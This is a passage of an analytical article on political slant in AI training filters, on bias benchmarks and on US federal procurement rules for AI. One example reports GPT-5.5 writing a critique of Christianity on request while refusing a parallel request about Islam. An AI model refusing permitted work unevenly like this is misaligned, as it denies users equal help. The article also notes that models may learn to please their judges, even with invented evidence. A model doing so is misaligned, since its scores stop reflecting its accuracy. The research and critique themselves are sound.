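| Error rates by lean | True documents removed: 2.0% left, 6.1% right. False documents caught: 80% on each side |
| Uncertainty | A gap of 4.1 points in false removal rates, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 5.8 |
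| Label bias that would overturn the result | The panel calls 50% of right-leaning falsehoods true, or 37% at the lower end of the interval, and makes no such errors on the left |

An audit that finds no gap also needs the last entry, because biased labels can hide a slant as well as create the appearance of one.

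## Can slant be reduced without losing accuracy?

Developers can reduce slant without losing accuracy if the slant comes from mistakes, such as removing one side's true documents too often. But if one side's documents are false more often, forcing equal removals puts falsehoods back into the corpus. Developers can also try to correct a finished model. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat the two sides more alike, but they report no test of its factual accuracy.

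### What forced balance costs

The filter in case A has no slant, but it removes 9,800 right-leaning documents and 5,900 left-leaning ones. Suppose a developer restores 3,900 of the right-leaning documents at random to make the removals equal. About 82% of the removed documents are false, so the restored ones include about 3,180 false documents and 720 true ones. This raises the share of false documents in the right-leaning part of the corpus from 2.2% to 5.5%.

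She could instead remove another 3,900 left-leaning documents at random. This would add no falsehoods, but it would discard about 3,860 true documents.

It would take less work to leave the filter alone and repeat 3,900 of the right-leaning documents that passed it. Each side would then supply 94,100 documents, and only about 86 of the repeats would be false. The Olmo team already repeats high-scoring pages. However, repeating pages adds no new arguments and leaves the removal rates unequal.

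In case B, the filter wrongly removes 5,800 true right-leaning documents. Lowering its false removal rate for the right from 6.1% to 2%, the rate for the left, would also restore 3,900 documents, but all of them would be true. The filter would then remove 5,900 documents from each side, and its precision on the right would rise from 41% to 68%. This would improve both accuracy and balance, but the developer has to be able to find the mistakes. If she instead restored 3,900 documents chosen at random from those removed on the right, about 1,590 of them would be false.

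### Correcting labels, thresholds and panels

If biased labels caused the mistakes, the most direct fix is to correct the labels. Case B could arise if raters labelled 10,000 right-leaning documents false when 5,000 of them were true. Suppose a second panel checks those labels against public records and corrects 4,000 of the 5,000 errors. If the retrained filter still removes 80% of true documents labelled false and 2% of true documents labelled true, its false removal rate for right-leaning documents falls from 6.1% to 2.8%.

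The panel should also check right-leaning documents labelled true, and left-leaning documents with either label. If it checks only right-leaning documents labelled false, its corrections can never increase the number of right-leaning documents removed, even if other labels are wrong.

A developer who can't relabel can change the score at which the filter removes a document. If she raises the threshold for right-leaning documents until the false removal rates match, the filter will treat true documents from both sides equally, but it will usually catch fewer falsehoods. Suppose the change in case B lowers the right's false removal rate to 2% and the catch rate from 80% to 65%. The filter then keeps 3,900 more true documents and 750 more false ones, which makes the right-leaning text less accurate by raising its false share from 1.1% to 1.8%.

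Matching error rates also requires accurate labels. If a panel labeled half of the right's false claims as true, a developer who trusted it would loosen the filter in case A, even though nothing is wrong with that filter.

Recruiting raters from both parties helps, but the best rule for combining their labels depends on the mistakes they make. If raters excuse their own side's falsehoods, a document should count as false when either party's panel calls it false, because each panel will catch the falsehoods the other excuses. If raters condemn the other side's true documents, a document should count as false only when both panels agree, as in bridging. If each panel excuses half of its own side's falsehoods and the developer still requires both panels to agree, the labels will treat the two sides equally but miss half of all the falsehoods. Checking a sample of claims against records would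 show which kind of mistake is more common.

Developers can hide party cues from raters by removing the author's party and the outlet's name from a document. This does little harm to accuracy when raters can check a claim directly. If the claim is hard to check, raters can't use the outlet's record as evidence, and the wording may still reveal the author's politics.

None of these corrections settles questions about values, which have no correct label to restore. For those questions, a developer can instead require a fair account of each position. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a policy, which aims for Claude models to be factually accurate on every topic but to present multiple perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. Somebody still has to decide which questions are settled, and the Pew survey suggests that this decision can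 also be slanted.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues wanted to reduce slant that a reader can see only by comparing answers. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity on request. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

The researchers took Wikipedia's list of about 1,000 controversial issues and kept around 500 with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics. They turned these into 1,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

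Half of the prompts are questions about how good or bad one side's position is. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers, rating direct answers with specific evidence higher than refusals or heavy hedging.

The other half simply ask the model to describe a topic. For each topic, Gemini first wrote two sample answers, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin, under instructions to make no incorrect claims. It then placed the trained model's answer on a scale between the two samples and rated how much substance the answer had:

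reward = points for balance × points for substance

The reward is an answer's points for balance multiplied by its points for substance. An answer midway between the samples gets 4 points for balance, a moderately slanted one gets 2, and a strongly slanted one gets 1. An answer with evidence and a real conclusion gets 3 points for substance, an evasive one gets 1, and an empty one gets 0. A balanced, substantive answer therefore earns 12, a balanced but evasive one earns 4, and a substantive but strongly slanted one earns 3. Multiplying the points keeps the model from earning a high reward by saying nothing.

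The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, and tested it on 50 pairs of counterparts, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They varied the wording to produce 1,000 pairs of requests, and GPT-5.5 scored the answers. Consistency of framing, which measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric about both subjects, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%.

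Phan and colleagues call the second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over all answers. A model that helped the left fully and the right not at all would score 50%, as would one that gave everyone partial help. The score after training is more informative because an average of 95.1% over equal numbers of answers means the two sides' scores can't differ by more than about 10 points.

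The framing result depends more on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the trained model scored 45.2%, still more than double the untrained model's 20.6%. The training and the test also used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, so the model may have learned these judges' criteria.

In a separate test, the model chose between American policy proposals. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0. It became more centrist but stayed on the Democratic side. Another language model simulated the politicians' preferences, so these positions are approximate.

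The method might make the model more or less accurate. Gemini's instructions encouraged answers with dates, statistics and court cases, which could make the model more informative. But they did not require Gemini to verify this evidence, so an invented statistic might score as high as a real one. Asking the model factual questions with known answers before and after training would show whether it had started to make things up.

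Rewarding the midpoint between two spun accounts may also give one side too much credit when the evidence mostly supports the other. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of manipulation techniques, which should discourage this, and they acknowledge that the midpoint is not necessarily the consensus position. They also checked that Gemini's left- and right-wing samples were clearly different, but not that both were equally far from neutral; if the right-wing samples were milder, the midpoint would lean left.

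A developer can try to reduce slant with instructions instead of training. Claude Opus 4.7 became more balanced, partly by taking fewer definite positions, when Phan and colleagues gave it Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. Its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

### How to measure slant in a finished model

To control for accuracy, a test of slant must be able to tell whether a difference between two answers reflects bias or is justified by the evidence. The main tests measure stance, effort or tone, but not whether the answers are true.

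*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measured the stance of model-written texts on 212 political issues. Its prompts combined 3,916 templates from real users' requests, such as "write a blog about", with neutral, positive and negative wordings of each issue. A language model then classified each text as positive, negative or neutral about the issue. With neutral wording, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the issues, and on 111 of these the stance was positive or negative.

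All eight models in the study, all from 2024, were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on a subset of 20 issues. But a model can take a consistent stance without being slanted. Röttger and colleagues accept, for example, that models should write negatively about domestic violence. A negative text about a contested policy could reflect either the evidence or a preference, and a stance label doesn't show which.

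Anthropic's test measures whether a model puts similar effort into opposing political requests. It uses 1,350 pairs, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A second model grades whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, and its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral answers that avoided the request.

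A test that compares the strength of evidence in two answers does not check whether that evidence is accurate. A model could pass by inventing equally impressive studies for both sides, or fail by accurately reporting that there is good research for one position and little for the other. Like a rule of equal removal, the test treats a difference in outcomes as slant.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead scores single answers to about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political perspectives. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Ordinary factual disagreement with the user does not count as dismissing a view, so a model can correct a falsehood without losing points, but the score does not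 measure whether the correction is right.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often political answers are slanted.

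Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of models' answers to political questions, and people in both parties tended to see the answers as left-leaning. This agreement makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. But an accurate answer can sound partisan if one party repeats the same facts more often, so perceived slant doesn't control for accuracy either.

The table shows scores from May 2026, when Phan and colleagues ran both their own test and Anthropic's, so it doesn't include models released later that year.

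| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Models that score around 90% for even-handedness score only about 40% for consistent framing, so a model can look much more or less biased depending on which score is reported. The set-up also affects the results. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports 95% for Opus 4.7, rather than 90%, and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Different instructions to the model could explain the gap.

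The tests also differ in the behaviour they reward. Phan and colleagues mark down answers that discuss opposing views at length, while Anthropic treats how often models acknowledge such views as a sign that they consider counterarguments. The consistency training rewards a definite conclusion, but OpenAI penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own.

To control for accuracy, a grader could first check the factual claims in both answers against evidence. It could then compare tone and effort only where the evidence for the two sides is similar, or where the question is purely about values.

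### Rules for AI that the US government buys

US federal agencies must consider both accuracy and neutrality when they buy language models. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by budget director Vought (2025), sets out how agencies should apply the order's two principles.

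"Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

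Vought's guidance required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and must give users a way to report violations. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding sensitive details such as the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance sets no minimum score for either principle. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

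The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many government purchasing contracts, spent much of 2026 turning these principles into a standard clause. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma", according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the June draft was stricter because it would have required contractors to ensure that a model complied, not just make commercial efforts to achieve compliance.

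A contractors' coalition objected that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" when another company built the model (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final version dropped most of the neutrality wording, including the ban on building in partisan judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report, within seven days, changes that materially increase bias or reduce truthfulness. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language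 of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order has not changed.

The administration treats truth and neutrality as compatible. Vought describes the order's aim as reliable outputs free from ideological bias. The neutrality principle prohibits manipulation and deliberate partisanship, but not facts that suit one party. On this reading, an accurate answer about climate change complies with both principles.

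Critics doubt that agencies can apply the principles so neatly. Hagendorff expects honest models to look left-leaning and sees a direct conflict between accuracy and demands to remove that lean. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes him accusing researchers who call the lean a problem of "actively arguing against AI alignment".

Others object that the rules are vague. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University calls the neutrality requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label content "ideological" to justify rejecting a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political pressure, but warns that officials could interpret even its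 wording about accuracy broadly.

Testing for the two principles could bring them into conflict, although they don't conflict as written. Vought gives paired political prompts as an example of a bias test that vendors might report, and an accurate model can fail such a test when the evidence favours one side. The March draft's treatment of diversity programmes raises a similar problem. Whether employers ought to run such programmes is a question of values, but an official who treated the whole subject as dogma could penalise a model for correctly answering a factual question, such as whether the programmes increase the hiring of minority applicants.
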